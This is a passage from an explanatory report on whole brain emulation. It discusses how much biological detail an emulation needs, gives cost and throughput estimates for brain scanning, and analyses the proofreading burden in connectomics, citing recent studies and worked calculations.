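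Neuromodulators are a bigger worry. These chemicals, such as dopamine, change how neurons respond to other signals, and many diffuse to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Biologists knew of more than 200 by 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom say that modelling them is probably crucial because they affect mood, learning and perception, but Zanichelli and colleagues found that most models in 2025 still left them out.

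The worm *C. elegans* provides the best evidence about signalling outside synapses. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk by Barry Bentley, who reported that only about 1 percent of the worm's neuron pairs with correlated activity have a synapse between them. This figure overstates how much signalling happens outside synapses, since a chain of synapses or a shared input can also make two neurons' activity correlate. *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the worm's networks, found that signals outside synapses specialise in keeping the worm alive and regulating its body. A model without these signals might therefore look accurate for a few seconds but go wrong over hours.

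Glial cells, which support and insulate neurons, make up about 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. Renaud Jolivet told the same workshop that emulation researchers neglect them and have no good models of what they compute. Calcium waves spread through networks of glia, and glia can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rated glia as only a "possible" requirement. Including them would take much more memory, but they act over seconds, so the computer could update them less often than neurons.

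At a gap junction, channels join two cells directly, so current passes between them without a neurotransmitter. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of the worm's movement circuit in which gap junctions and synapses appear to work together to produce the worm's stereotyped activity. But gap junctions seem to be relatively rare in mammals, so they may matter less in a human emulation.

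Nearly everyone agrees that an emulation needs plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom predict that without it, an emulated person would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. People disagree about how much of the chemistry to include. About 200 substances take part in plasticity, but many may duplicate a few core functions, and a handful of variables per synapse probably covers most of what experimenters have observed. Long-term changes also depend on gene activity, which has to be modeled at level 7 unless a simple rule can replace it. An emulation that ran for only a few days could leave out the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week.

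### Finding the right level by experiment

Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of detail a strictly empirical question and recommend starting with more detail than is probably necessary. Researchers would record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same worm, fish or fly and build a model from all of these data. They could then remove one ingredient at a time, refit the model and compare its predictions with recordings they had held back. A possible starting point is BAAIWorm, which *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes as a detailed model of the worm's neurons coupled to a simulated body and surroundings.

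A refitted model can match recordings for the wrong reasons, so a stricter test is to disturb the model and the animal in the same way and compare their responses. Experimenters have used light to activate worm neurons one at a time while measuring how the others respond. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the published version of the movement model, shows a map of the model's simulated responses beside the measured map.

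Deciding what counts as a pass is hard because the result depends on the task and on what is measured. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) removed neurons, not biophysical detail, from simulations of the fly's nervous system, but the same difficulties would arise when removing detail. A circuit of 148 neurons was enough for simulated walking in all 32 final tests, but no circuit made by removing one or two of its neurons was. When only the task changed, the best circuits found were quite different. Apart from the input and motor neurons that every circuit had to keep, the two circuits used 11 neurons between them and shared only 3. The 148-neuron circuit also reportedly keeps the rhythm of walking but no longer adjusts its frequency to the stimulus, so it would fail a test that included speed.

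Mahdavi and colleagues also measured whether removals interact. Let D be the loss of performance after removing some parts. For two parts i and j, with everything else in place, the interaction is

γ = D(none) + D(i and j) − D(i) − D(j).

A positive γ means that removing both parts does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each one alone. Researchers might find no harm from leaving out glia in one test and gap junctions in another, but leaving out both could still do harm.

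Nobody has yet run the full series of removals on a whole animal, but some recent results are relevant. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* recounts that when Shiu's group shuffled the synapse strengths in their fly model, its activity changed considerably, which suggests that much of the relevant information lies in the wiring. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that models with the fly's real visual wiring outperformed random networks with a similar wiring budget and similar connection lengths, although random networks without those limits did better still. This is evidence of what the wiring can compute, but only indirect evidence of whether simple neurons with that wiring would behave like a fly's.

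Whittington and Dorrell argue that few biological details determine which algorithms a brain uses. Simple artificial networks reproduce the responses of many real neurons if the networks' firing rates cannot be negative and their energy use is kept low. They guess that ion channels, dendrites and glia mostly play a lesser role, but admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". The thesis also concerns the brain's general methods, whereas copying a particular brain requires the values stored in it too. A detail that has no effect on the methods can still affect those values.

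The recent evidence favours levels 4 and 5 for fast sensing and movement in small animals. It includes little about mood, long-term memory or a week of work, for which neuromodulators and gene activity would matter most. Levels 4 to 6 are still a reasonable assumption for planning, but if that assumption is wrong, emulation is more likely to need finer detail than coarser.

| Level | Scanning | Data processing | Simulation |
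|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Little or no anatomy | A theory of how the mind works | Very light |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections between regions | A theory of what each region computes | Light |
| 3. Average activity | Connections between cells or groups of cells | Rules for average firing rates | Moderate |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Every neuron and synapse | A firing rule for each neuron; a strength and a learning rule for each synapse | A few variables per neuron and synapse, in very short time steps |
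| 5. Electrophysiology | Cell shapes and ion channel types as well | Electrical properties of each compartment | Many compartments per neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Signs of the local chemistry as well | Rules for how chemicals react and spread | Several chemicals in each compartment |
| 7. Proteome | Types and amounts of proteins | Rules linking proteins and genes to signalling | Many more variables, most of them slow |
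| 8–9. Protein complexes | States and positions of complexes | Rules for how complexes form, move and act | A detailed interior for every cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | Mostly known mechanics | Beyond foreseeable computers |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum states, which physics may prevent any scan from recording | Known physics | Possibly infeasible in principle |

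## Scanning: recording a brain's structure

Even a level 4 model, built from simple spiking neurons, needs a scan that shows every synapse, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is only 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that specialists usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometres wide. A voxel is a three-dimensional pixel that represents a small block of tissue. Finer levels also require chemical information, which is harder to get from the same piece of tissue.

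### Preserving, staining and cutting

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after blood stops flowing, so technicians preserve an animal's brain as they kill the animal. They pump a fixative such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels, which carry it close to every cell, and the fixative locks the proteins in place. A human donor's brain would need the same treatment very soon after death.

Unstained tissue shows little contrast under an electron beam, so technicians soak it in osmium, a heavy metal that collects in the fatty membranes of cells and gives each cell a dark outline. The stain has to spread evenly, which gets harder as the sample gets bigger. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal to map the mouse brain, listed staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue evenly as one of the technical hurdles. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*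 (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that newer recipes can stain a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so technicians would probably have to cut it into slabs first. Slabs about a millimetre thick have given reliable results, but bigger brains are harder to cut cleanly.

Next, technicians set the tissue in resin and shave off thin sections with a diamond knife. People used to collect the sections by hand, but machines now pick them up on a moving tape. One machine, GridTape, collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre in area and 40 nanometres thick. At that rate, one mouse brain would take 8.6 years. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 machines with wider blades could section a mouse brain in two days and a human brain in about 11 years.

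Some sections fold, tear or go missing. An axon that runs straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses about 33,000 sections of 30 nanometres, so losing one section in a thousand would interrupt it about 33 times. One missing section may do little harm, but thin axons bend, and after several missing sections in a row it can be impossible to tell which axon is which. The largest scan of a mouse's brain so far covered a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices, according to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?* Because some sections were lost, they had to reconstruct the cube in separate parts, as Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) report in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*.

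### Imaging with electrons, light and X-rays

A transmission electron microscope sends its beam through a section and records the electrons that come out the other side. It shows very fine detail across the section but none through its depth, so a section 45 nanometres thick gives voxels 45 nanometres deep.

A scanning electron microscope sweeps its beam over a surface and detects the electrons that the surface gives off. Operators can image sections they have already cut, or they can image the exposed face of a tissue block, remove a thin layer and image the new face. A focused ion beam can remove layers only 5 to 20 nanometres thick, which makes the voxels equally fine in every direction. However, the ion beam mills large samples unevenly, and it destroys each layer, so nobody can retake a bad image.

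*Imaging a 1 mm3 Volume of Rat Cortex Using a MultiBeam SEM* (2016) estimated that the fastest single-beam electron microscope would take about six years to scan a cubic millimetre. To speed up scanning, the manufacturer Zeiss built a microscope that splits its beam into 61. According to The Scientist's *The Expansion of Volume Electron Microscopy*, it works at close to 100 times the conventional speed. Zeiss now sells a 91-beam model, and HHMI Janelia's *Gas Cluster Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy* describes a 331-beam model as coming soon. These microscopes are fast only on wide samples, which a focused ion beam cannot mill. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, is therefore developing broader ion beams to use with them.

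Transmission microscopes have become faster too. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* describes a machine that steers its beam across nine image tiles before the stage holding the section has to move. This tripled the speed to an average of 300 million pixels a second, although the machine still spends only about 30 percent of its time taking pictures.

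Light microscopes are much cheaper, but they blur together features less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians fill the tissue with a gel, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel, break down the structures that hold the tissue together and add water. The gel swells and carries the proteins apart, ideally by the same factor in every direction. With a 24-fold enlargement, an ordinary light microscope can show features of about 15 nanometres.

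The best demonstration so far is LICONN, in which researchers expanded mouse brain tissue 16-fold and traced neurons in it. They imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues put the imaging rate at 17 million voxels a second, well below that of the fastest electron microscopes. But LICONN's voxels are larger, so it covers about as much tissue per day as the 61-beam microscope that scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex.

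Light-sheet microscopes, which light up a whole plane of tissue at once, could be far faster. Collins and colleagues calculated from the speed of one such microscope that, with tissue expanded 4.5-fold, it could scan about 0.28 cubic millimetres of original tissue a day, some 40 times the rate of the beam-deflecting electron microscope. Nobody has demonstrated this combination. The microscope's inventors expanded their sample only twofold and could not reconstruct some of the dendrites and synapses. Expansion can also distort tissue over long distances, and a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. It would have to be cut up, and there is no proper method for doing this before or after expansion.

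X-rays pass through millimetres of tissue, so they would require far fewer cuts. Researchers have used them to image large volumes at resolutions approaching 30 nanometres. Finer resolution requires doses that damage the sample, and the imaging needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator where beam time is heavily overbooked. One consortium plans to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to trace thin axons. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) reports the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue, but the images show only cell bodies, not axons or dendrites. Collins and colleagues still recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone spends heavily on a human connectome.

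| Method | Voxel size or resolution (nm) | Original tissue per machine per day (mm³) | Main source of damage or loss | Chemical information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscope with beam deflection | 3.6 × 3.6 × 45 | 0.007 (projected) | Lost and folded sections | Very little |
| 61-beam scanning electron microscope | 4 × 4 × 33 | 0.003 | Lost and folded sections | Very little |
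| Focused ion beam with scanning electron microscope | 10 or finer in every direction | Slow, with a single beam | Uneven milling | Very little |
| Expansion with a standard light microscope (LICONN) | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 | 0.0035 | Distortion and torn gel | Several chosen proteins |
| Expansion with a light-sheet microscope | 12.4 × 12.4 × 30 | 0.28 (calculated) | Distortion, and cuts between blocks | Several chosen proteins |
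| X-rays | About 30 at best | No comparable figure | Radiation damage | Little without special stains |

### Molecular labels and protein barcodes

An electron microscope produces grey images of membranes and dense clusters of protein. The images don't directly show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels a stretch of membrane contains, and gap junctions are hard to find in them at scale. Electron microscopy can therefore supply the wiring for a level 4 model, but not the extra detail a level 5 model needs.

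In expanded tissue, technicians can add antibodies that stick to a chosen protein and carry a fluorescent dye. After taking an image, they wash the antibodies off and apply another set. LICONN's developers labelled proteins on both sides of the synapse, which let them distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, and also labelled a protein found in gap junctions. They trained software to predict the location of some synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. If such predictions are also accurate in other tissue, a large scan will need fewer rounds of staining.

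Labels can also identify individual neurons. In 2007 researchers introduced Brainbow, which makes neurons produce random mixtures of fluorescent proteins in roughly 100 distinguishable colours. PRISM, from the research nonprofit E11 Bio, replaces the colours with a protein barcode. To create the barcodes, Park and colleagues injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses carrying genes for 18 marker proteins. Each infected neuron took up a random selection. Since each marker is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes.

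Park and colleagues expanded slices of the hippocampus fivefold and stained them in rounds for the 18 barcode markers and five synaptic proteins. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is missing. The team used this to reconnect neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. A gap of 100 micrometres equals more than 3,000 lost sections, too many to follow an axon across by shape alone.

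Barcodes might also reduce the amount of data a scan produces. PRISM's voxels measure 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres, about 200 times the volume of a 4 by 4 by 30 nanometre voxel. Even with 23 separate images of each spot, the scan would produce about one-ninth as much data. But the viruses labelled only some of the neurons in the sample, and such coarse voxels have not yet been shown to be enough when every neuron has a label.

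A human brain would need more markers. Twenty-five markers give about 33.5 million barcodes, so around 2,400 of the brain's 80 billion neurons would share each one. Shared barcodes cause the most confusion when the neurons touch. If each neuron connects to about 4,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same barcode is roughly 4,000 in 33.5 million. Across the whole brain, that makes about 10 million ambiguous neurons, which matches the total Zanichelli and colleagues give. In many of these cases, the neurons' positions would be enough to tell them apart.

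Delivering the barcodes is a bigger problem. The best virus that researchers can inject into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the marker proteins, so nobody can add these barcodes to an already preserved brain. A person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

### Why the scan destroys the brain

Preserving a brain with fixative kills the tissue. Electron microscopy then requires cutting the tissue into thin slices, because electrons cannot pass through thick ones, while expansion microscopy breaks down the structures that hold cells together. A scanner that left the brain intact would have to record the same detail through a living person's skull.

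No existing scanner comes close to resolving the connections between neurons in a living brain. A typical magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) voxel is about a millimetre wide, and the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers scanned contained about 16,000 neurons. A team at Fudan University in China built a model of a human brain in 2024 from an MRI scan of one researcher and, as Schons explains, had to guess how the neurons connected. Light scatters in thick tissue. X-rays penetrate it well, but the dose needed to see synapses damages even dead samples. A living brain also moves with every heartbeat by much more than the width of an axon.

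Destructive scanning allows only one attempt per brain, so researchers have to decide in advance what to record. They can image sections on tape again and restain some of them, but an ion beam destroys the tissue it removes. If they later discover that a model needs data on a receptor they didn't label, they may have to start again with another brain. This is a practical reason to work out how much detail a model needs on small animals first.

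### The size of the job

Whether scanning is ready depends on how long a scan takes as well as on its resolution. Electron microscopes reached resolutions finer than 10 nanometres in the 1930s and finer than 2 nanometres in 1944. The usual mistake is to consider only whether microscopes can see synapses, which would imply that scanning has been ready for about 80 years. Hanson's requirement of scans with "enough" spatial and chemical resolution invites this mistake, because resolution doesn't measure scanning time.

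A voxel of 4 by 4 by 30 nanometres has a volume of 480 cubic nanometres, and a cubic millimetre is 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. The number of voxels per cubic millimetre is therefore

10¹⁸ / 480 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵,

or about 2 quadrillion. At one byte each, they fill about 2 petabytes. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains about 2.5 × 10²¹ voxels, which take up 2.5 zettabytes. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so finishing in a year requires about 80 trillion voxels a second.

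According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a 91-beam microscope can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts but averages only 100 to 200 million once stoppages and sample changes are included. At 200 million, scanning a whole brain would take about 400,000 of these microscopes. It would still take more than 100,000 of a 331-beam model, even if speed rose in proportion to the number of beams. With the beam-deflecting microscope, it would take about 265,000, assuming they never stopped. At $500,000 each, these would cost over $130 billion.

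Larger voxels, 18 nanometres wide, have 12 times the volume and so reduce the required rate to about 6.5 trillion voxels a second. This width is near the limit of what Collins and colleagues consider traceable. With the undemonstrated light-sheet method, a year-long human scan would then take about 11,400 microscopes, which would cost $3.4 billion at $300,000 each. The equipment estimate therefore falls by a factor of about 40 if expansion works as well on whole brains as the calculation assumes. Whether it does is the largest uncertainty in forecasts of scanning.

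Storage is less of an obstacle. The full 2.5 zettabytes would fill about a sixth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025 and cost about $27 billion to store at the 2023 price of hard disks. But researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without much harm to later tracing. If that works at scale, the cost would fall to about $215 million. Before compression, the data would arrive at 80 terabytes a second. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider already produce roughly a petabyte a second, though they discard most of it immediately.

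### What has been scanned so far

| Sample | Volume (mm³) | Voxels at 4 × 4 × 30 nm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | 0.02 to 0.04 | 40 to 80 trillion | Scanned several times |
| Mouse visual cortex | 1 | 2 quadrillion | Scanned in six months with six microscopes |
| Human cortex | 1 | 2 quadrillion | Scanned in 326 days with one 61-beam microscope |
| One-thirtieth of a mouse brain | 17 | 35 quadrillion | Planned for 2028 |
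| Whole mouse brain | 500 | 1 quintillion | No complete scan |
| Whole human brain | 1,200,000 | 2.5 sextillion | No plan at synaptic resolution |

Scanning the female fly brain took 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a map of a male's entire central nervous system. The cube of mouse cortex is only a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, but it has 25 to 60 times the volume of a fly's brain and, according to Princeton University (2025), contains more than half a billion connections.

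The next step up is a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that began in 2023. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033. In one of its projects, Harvard and Princeton will each use a 91-beam microscope on the mouse's hippocampal region (Drug Target Review, *Documenting the mammalian brain using machine learning*). The Allen Institute leads another of the programme's centres. In Britain, the research charity Wellcome made a grant in 2024 for work it describes as running from the first vertebrate connectomes "to the mouse and beyond" (*Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*).

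The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* estimates that a complete map of the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Collins and colleagues suggest that a human connectome would take roughly 25 to 50 years with expansion microscopy, but they call that estimate highly uncertain. They think electron microscopy alone is unlikely to produce one for a very long time.

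### What a forecaster should follow

The volume that one machine scans in a day is the most direct measure of progress. The microscope time needed to scan a cubic millimetre fell from an estimated six years in 2016 to three years in a 2020 study, then to less than a year for the human sample. The beam-deflecting microscope should need about five months, including stoppages. This is roughly a 15-fold improvement in eight years, though the figures come from different kinds of microscope, and the first and last are projections.

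Comparing microscopes by speed alone can mislead forecasters, because prices differ widely. The 61-beam microscope is more than three times as fast as each microscope in the 2020 study, but it cost $4 million, while the older ones cost $250,000 each. Collins and colleagues calculate that $100 million worth of the older machines could scan a mouse brain in under four years, while $100 million worth of 61-beam machines would take 17.5 years. Speed comparisons also have to state the voxel size, because a microscope can cover more tissue by recording it less finely.

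Cost per cubic millimetre takes account of both speed and price. According to Schons, a 2023 Wellcome report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years. E11 Bio (2024) uses the upper figure in its own breakdown. The Wellcome range works out to $400,000 to $600,000 per cubic millimetre, and at that rate a human brain would cost $480 billion to $720 billion. To scan one for $10 billion, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 50 to 70, to about $8,300 per cubic millimetre.

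Even the 2023 estimate may be optimistic. The plan requires about 1,750 hours of microscope time per cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the running costs of today's advanced machines at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. At those rates, a cubic millimetre would cost at least $1.7 million. Scaling an estimate from mice to people can also introduce error. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 to reach about $100 billion for the first human one. That multiplier is close to the ratio of neurons, but the cost of scanning depends on volume, and a human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

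The number of consecutive sections lost matters as much as the total. A project that loses one section in a thousand at random may be better off than one that loses fewer sections in long runs. Lost sections will matter less if barcodes work throughout a brain, because software could then match the neuron fragments on either side of a gap.

Two figures measure how close scans are to what levels 5 and 6 require: the number of the brain's own molecules labelled in a scan that also shows every synapse, and the volume of that scan. Only five of PRISM's 23 channels show the brain's own proteins, while the other 18 show artificial markers. Its sample was only a hundredth of a cubic millimetre.

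The record for the largest volume scanned is a poorer guide, because it depends on what scientists want to fund. The Transmitter reports that Davi Bock, whose lab imaged the female fly's brain, is building a $19 million service to make smaller scans for biologists who lack the equipment, rather than pursuing another "Mount Everest" of a connectome. Their orders could make scanning cheaper for years without changing the record.

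## Data processing: from images to a wiring diagram

A finished scan is a stack of images, and no single image shows a whole neuron. An axon appears in each image as a small outline packed among hundreds of others. Software has to follow each outline through the stack. For electron microscope scans, Zanichelli and colleagues call proofreading the software's output the biggest bottleneck in time and cost.

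### From pictures to cells and synapses

Sections stretch and shift while machines cut and image them, so software first warps each image to match its neighbours in the stack. A misalignment as wide as a thin axon can make the software join two different axons. Zanichelli and colleagues name poor alignment as a dominant cause of tracing errors. The best methods leave misalignments in as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs. Even at that rate, a straight millimetre of axon, which crosses about 33,000 sections, could meet about 20 misalignments.

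The next step, segmentation, labels each voxel with the cell it belongs to. In one common method, a neural network estimates whether each voxel lies in the same cell as its neighbors. A second program then groups voxels into fragments and joins fragments that have no clear membrane between them.

A flood-filling network, which Google researchers introduced in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016), skips the boundary map and fills one cell at a time:

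1. The program picks a seed, a voxel that probably lies inside a cell.
2. The network receives a small box of the image around the seed, together with a map of the voxels already assigned to this cell. It gives every voxel in the box a probability of belonging to the same cell.
3. Where the probability is high near a face of the box, the program moves the box in that direction and runs the network again. The filled region spreads along the branch.
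4. When the probability is low in every direction, the program locks the cell's voxels and picks a new seed elsewhere.

The network receives its own earlier results, so it can use the shape of the branch it has traced so far to get past a smudge or a faint membrane. It can also test whether two finished fragments belong together, as the review *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019) notes. However, it needs a lot of computing because it has to run many times for every cell. *Cross-Classification Clustering* (2018) describes a way to track many cells at once and points out that a one-megapixel image may contain hundreds of them.

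Other software finds the synapses and records each as a pair of points, one on the sending cell and one on the receiving cell. Nobody could do this by hand at a large scale. According to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*, a person needs about 0.1 hours to search the images of one cubic micrometre for synapses. A cubic millimetre is a billion times larger, so searching it would take 100 million hours.

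### Splits and merges

Proofreaders mostly correct splits, where the software cut a neuron into pieces, and merges, where it fused different neurons. A split leaves a fragment with no cell body, so it is unclear which neuron its synapses belong to. In a running model, the affected pathway would be too weak or missing. A merge gives one neuron another's connections, which creates pathways that the brain didn't have.

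Merges are also more dangerous than splits because successive merges can join many neurons together. If merges joined neurons at random, the neurons would begin to form one giant cluster once there was more than one merge for every two neurons, by a standard result about random networks. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that researchers have scanned contains roughly 120,000 neurons, so the limit would be about 60,000 merges. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* puts the total length of axon in such a cube at 4 kilometres or more, which makes the limit about one merge per 67 millimetres of axon. Real merges join neighbours, so the exact limit would differ, but developers still have good reason to prefer splits.

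PATHFINDER, a system from Google and the Janelia research campus, follows this approach. It starts from a segmentation with too many splits and searches for the best way to join the fragments. A classifier scores each proposed assembly by its shape, which helps where the images are ambiguous, because two axons fused by mistake often make a shape that no real axon has. *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann et al., 2026) improved the classifier by adding artificial examples of bad joins to its training data. This cut the remaining errors in a sample of mouse cortex by 4.4 percent, from 0.79 to 0.76 splits and merges per millimetre of axon.

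### Why a low error rate is not low enough

An error every 1.3 millimetres sounds rare for a fibre far thinner than a hair. But axons are long. Dividing 4 kilometres of axon by 120,000 neurons gives about 33 millimetres each, a rough average because some of the axons in the cube come from cells outside it. If errors fall independently at a rate *r* per millimetre, the chance that an axon of length *L* has none is e^(−*rL*). At 0.79 errors per millimetre, the results are:

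| Length of axon | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 mm | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5 mm | 4 | 2% |
| 33 mm | 26 | About 1 in 200 billion |

Real errors cluster where the tissue is damaged, so more axons would be error-free than the table suggests, but the average number of errors would be the same. For 90 percent of 33-millimetre axons to have no errors, the error rate would have to fall about 250-fold, to less than one per 300 millimetres.

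Some errors do more harm than others. A split at the tip of a branch may lose a few synapses, while a split near the cell body can lose almost the whole axon. An emulation could probably tolerate many splits at branch tips, though nobody has measured how many.

### The main reconstructions

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Fully proofread | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 | All | 33 person-years |
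| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | 104 at release | More than 3.5 hours per neuron |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 | About 1,700 | More than a million edits |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | Preprint 2025, completion announced 2026 | 166,691 | All | Years of expert work |

In the female fly's brain, fly laboratories first proofread the neurons they were interested in, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge then proofread most of the rest with help from volunteers (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The 33 person-years of proofreading come to about 28 minutes per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

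Several sources describe the same male fly connectome, so someone could count it twice. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), an October preprint, describes 166,691 fully proofread neurons, sorted into 11,691 types. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) announced the finished map in September, and Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers it as version 1.0. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

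The two mammal samples are at a much earlier stage. Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the human sample in 2024, using tissue surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Google segmented it on thousands of its specialised AI chips and the software found about 150 million synapses, but the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports 1,046,656 proofreading edits up to September 2024, but these completed only about 2 percent of the neurons. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, are the hardest to proofread. Proofreading just the local part of one pyramidal cell's axon takes about 40 hours, roughly 85 times the average for a whole fly neuron.

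### How much labour a human brain would need

At the human sample's rate of 3.5 hours of correction per neuron, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. This estimate could be too high, because most of those neurons are very small cells in the cerebellum. It could also be too low, because the sample was a slab only 170 micrometres thick and most of each long axon lay outside it. If the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex each needed the mouse figure of 40 hours, the cortex alone would take 640 billion hours.

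PATHFINDER would greatly reduce these totals. Google's figure for it, about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, appears to be the amount of tissue one person can proofread in an hour after the software has run, not the speed of the software itself. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the system increases proofreading throughput 84-fold, which would imply an earlier rate of 800 cubic micrometres an hour. The older estimate behind that comparison, which Rieger and colleagues also use, is 300,000 person-years for a mouse brain. Spread over 500 cubic millimetres, that comes to about 830 cubic micrometres per working hour, close to the implied 800.

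| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Hours at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour | 7.4 million | 18 billion |
| Person-years | 3,700 | 8.9 million |
| Cost at $10 an hour | $74 million | $179 billion |

The estimate of 18 billion hours for a human brain is about 17 times lower than the first estimate. The drop is smaller than 84-fold because the first estimate already assumed faster proofreading per cubic millimetre than the old mouse figure did. The job would still take 10,000 full-time proofreaders almost 900 years. To finish in ten years, the same workforce would need software that reduced the work by a further factor of about 90.

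The 84-fold gain may also shrink in practice. At 0.79 errors per millimetre, the four kilometres of axon in a cubic millimetre contain about 3.2 million errors. At PATHFINDER's rate, a person would proofread that volume in about 14,900 hours, or 17 seconds per error. *Autoproof* (2025) equates attaching 200,000 loose fragments in the male fly's connectome with four years of a proofreader's work, or 2.4 minutes each. If corrections in the mouse took that long, PATHFINDER's gain would be closer to tenfold. A person might manage 17 seconds if the software led straight to each error and proposed a correction, but this still needs to be shown on a large volume. The test scan was also unusually good, without the lost sections and uneven staining that a whole brain would probably have.

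In April 2026, Google researchers Januszewski and Rieger wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that human checking was still the slowest step and that reconstructing whole mammal brains remained "far out of reach".

There are good reasons to expect more automation, though. Every correction a person makes is also a training example. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert decisions about splits and merges in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue in *ConnectomeBench2*, and trained a single network on all of them. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a method that cuts manual proofreading time by a third. *Autoproof* describes software that could deliver 90 percent of the value of one proofreading workflow for 20 percent of its cost. Combining these tools will save more only to the extent that they fix different errors. Protein barcodes, if they can be delivered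 to a whole brain, would help with many of the cases that can't be settled from a neuron's shape.

### The cost per neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Both figures cover the whole process, from preparing the tissue to proofreading. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, it would be about $50 in 2030. To reach $1 by then, it would have to halve every nine months.

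A forecast of $1 per neuron by 2030 therefore depends on a sudden improvement such as PATHFINDER's, rather than on the long trend. At $10 an hour and with the full 84-fold gain, proofreading would cost about $1.06 per neuron for a mouse brain's 70 million neurons and about $2.08 per neuron for a human brain. Scanning would add another $3 to $4 per neuron, based on Wellcome's 2023 estimate for a mouse brain.

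The trend also mixes animals whose neurons differ greatly in size. A larval zebrafish is a few millimetres long, so its axons are short. Proofreading the local axon of one mouse pyramidal cell costs about $400 in wages, and a company may charge a laboratory $500 to $1,000 for it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts expect the cost to fall below $100 soon, partly because a newer scan of mouse hippocampus needed a fifth as much proofreading for one kind of pyramidal axon.

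People often budget a round $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. The mouse figure, about $14 per neuron, comes from the 2023 Wellcome report and covers only proofreading. It is a minimum, since 300,000 person-years at $10 an hour would cost $6 billion. The human figure, about $1.16 per neuron, matches Schons's estimate. Using both budgets assumes that the price per neuron will fall about twelvefold between the mouse project and the human one. That is plausible if the mouse project produces the training data and the tools, but no mammal-sized project has yet tested this.

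### Signs of progress

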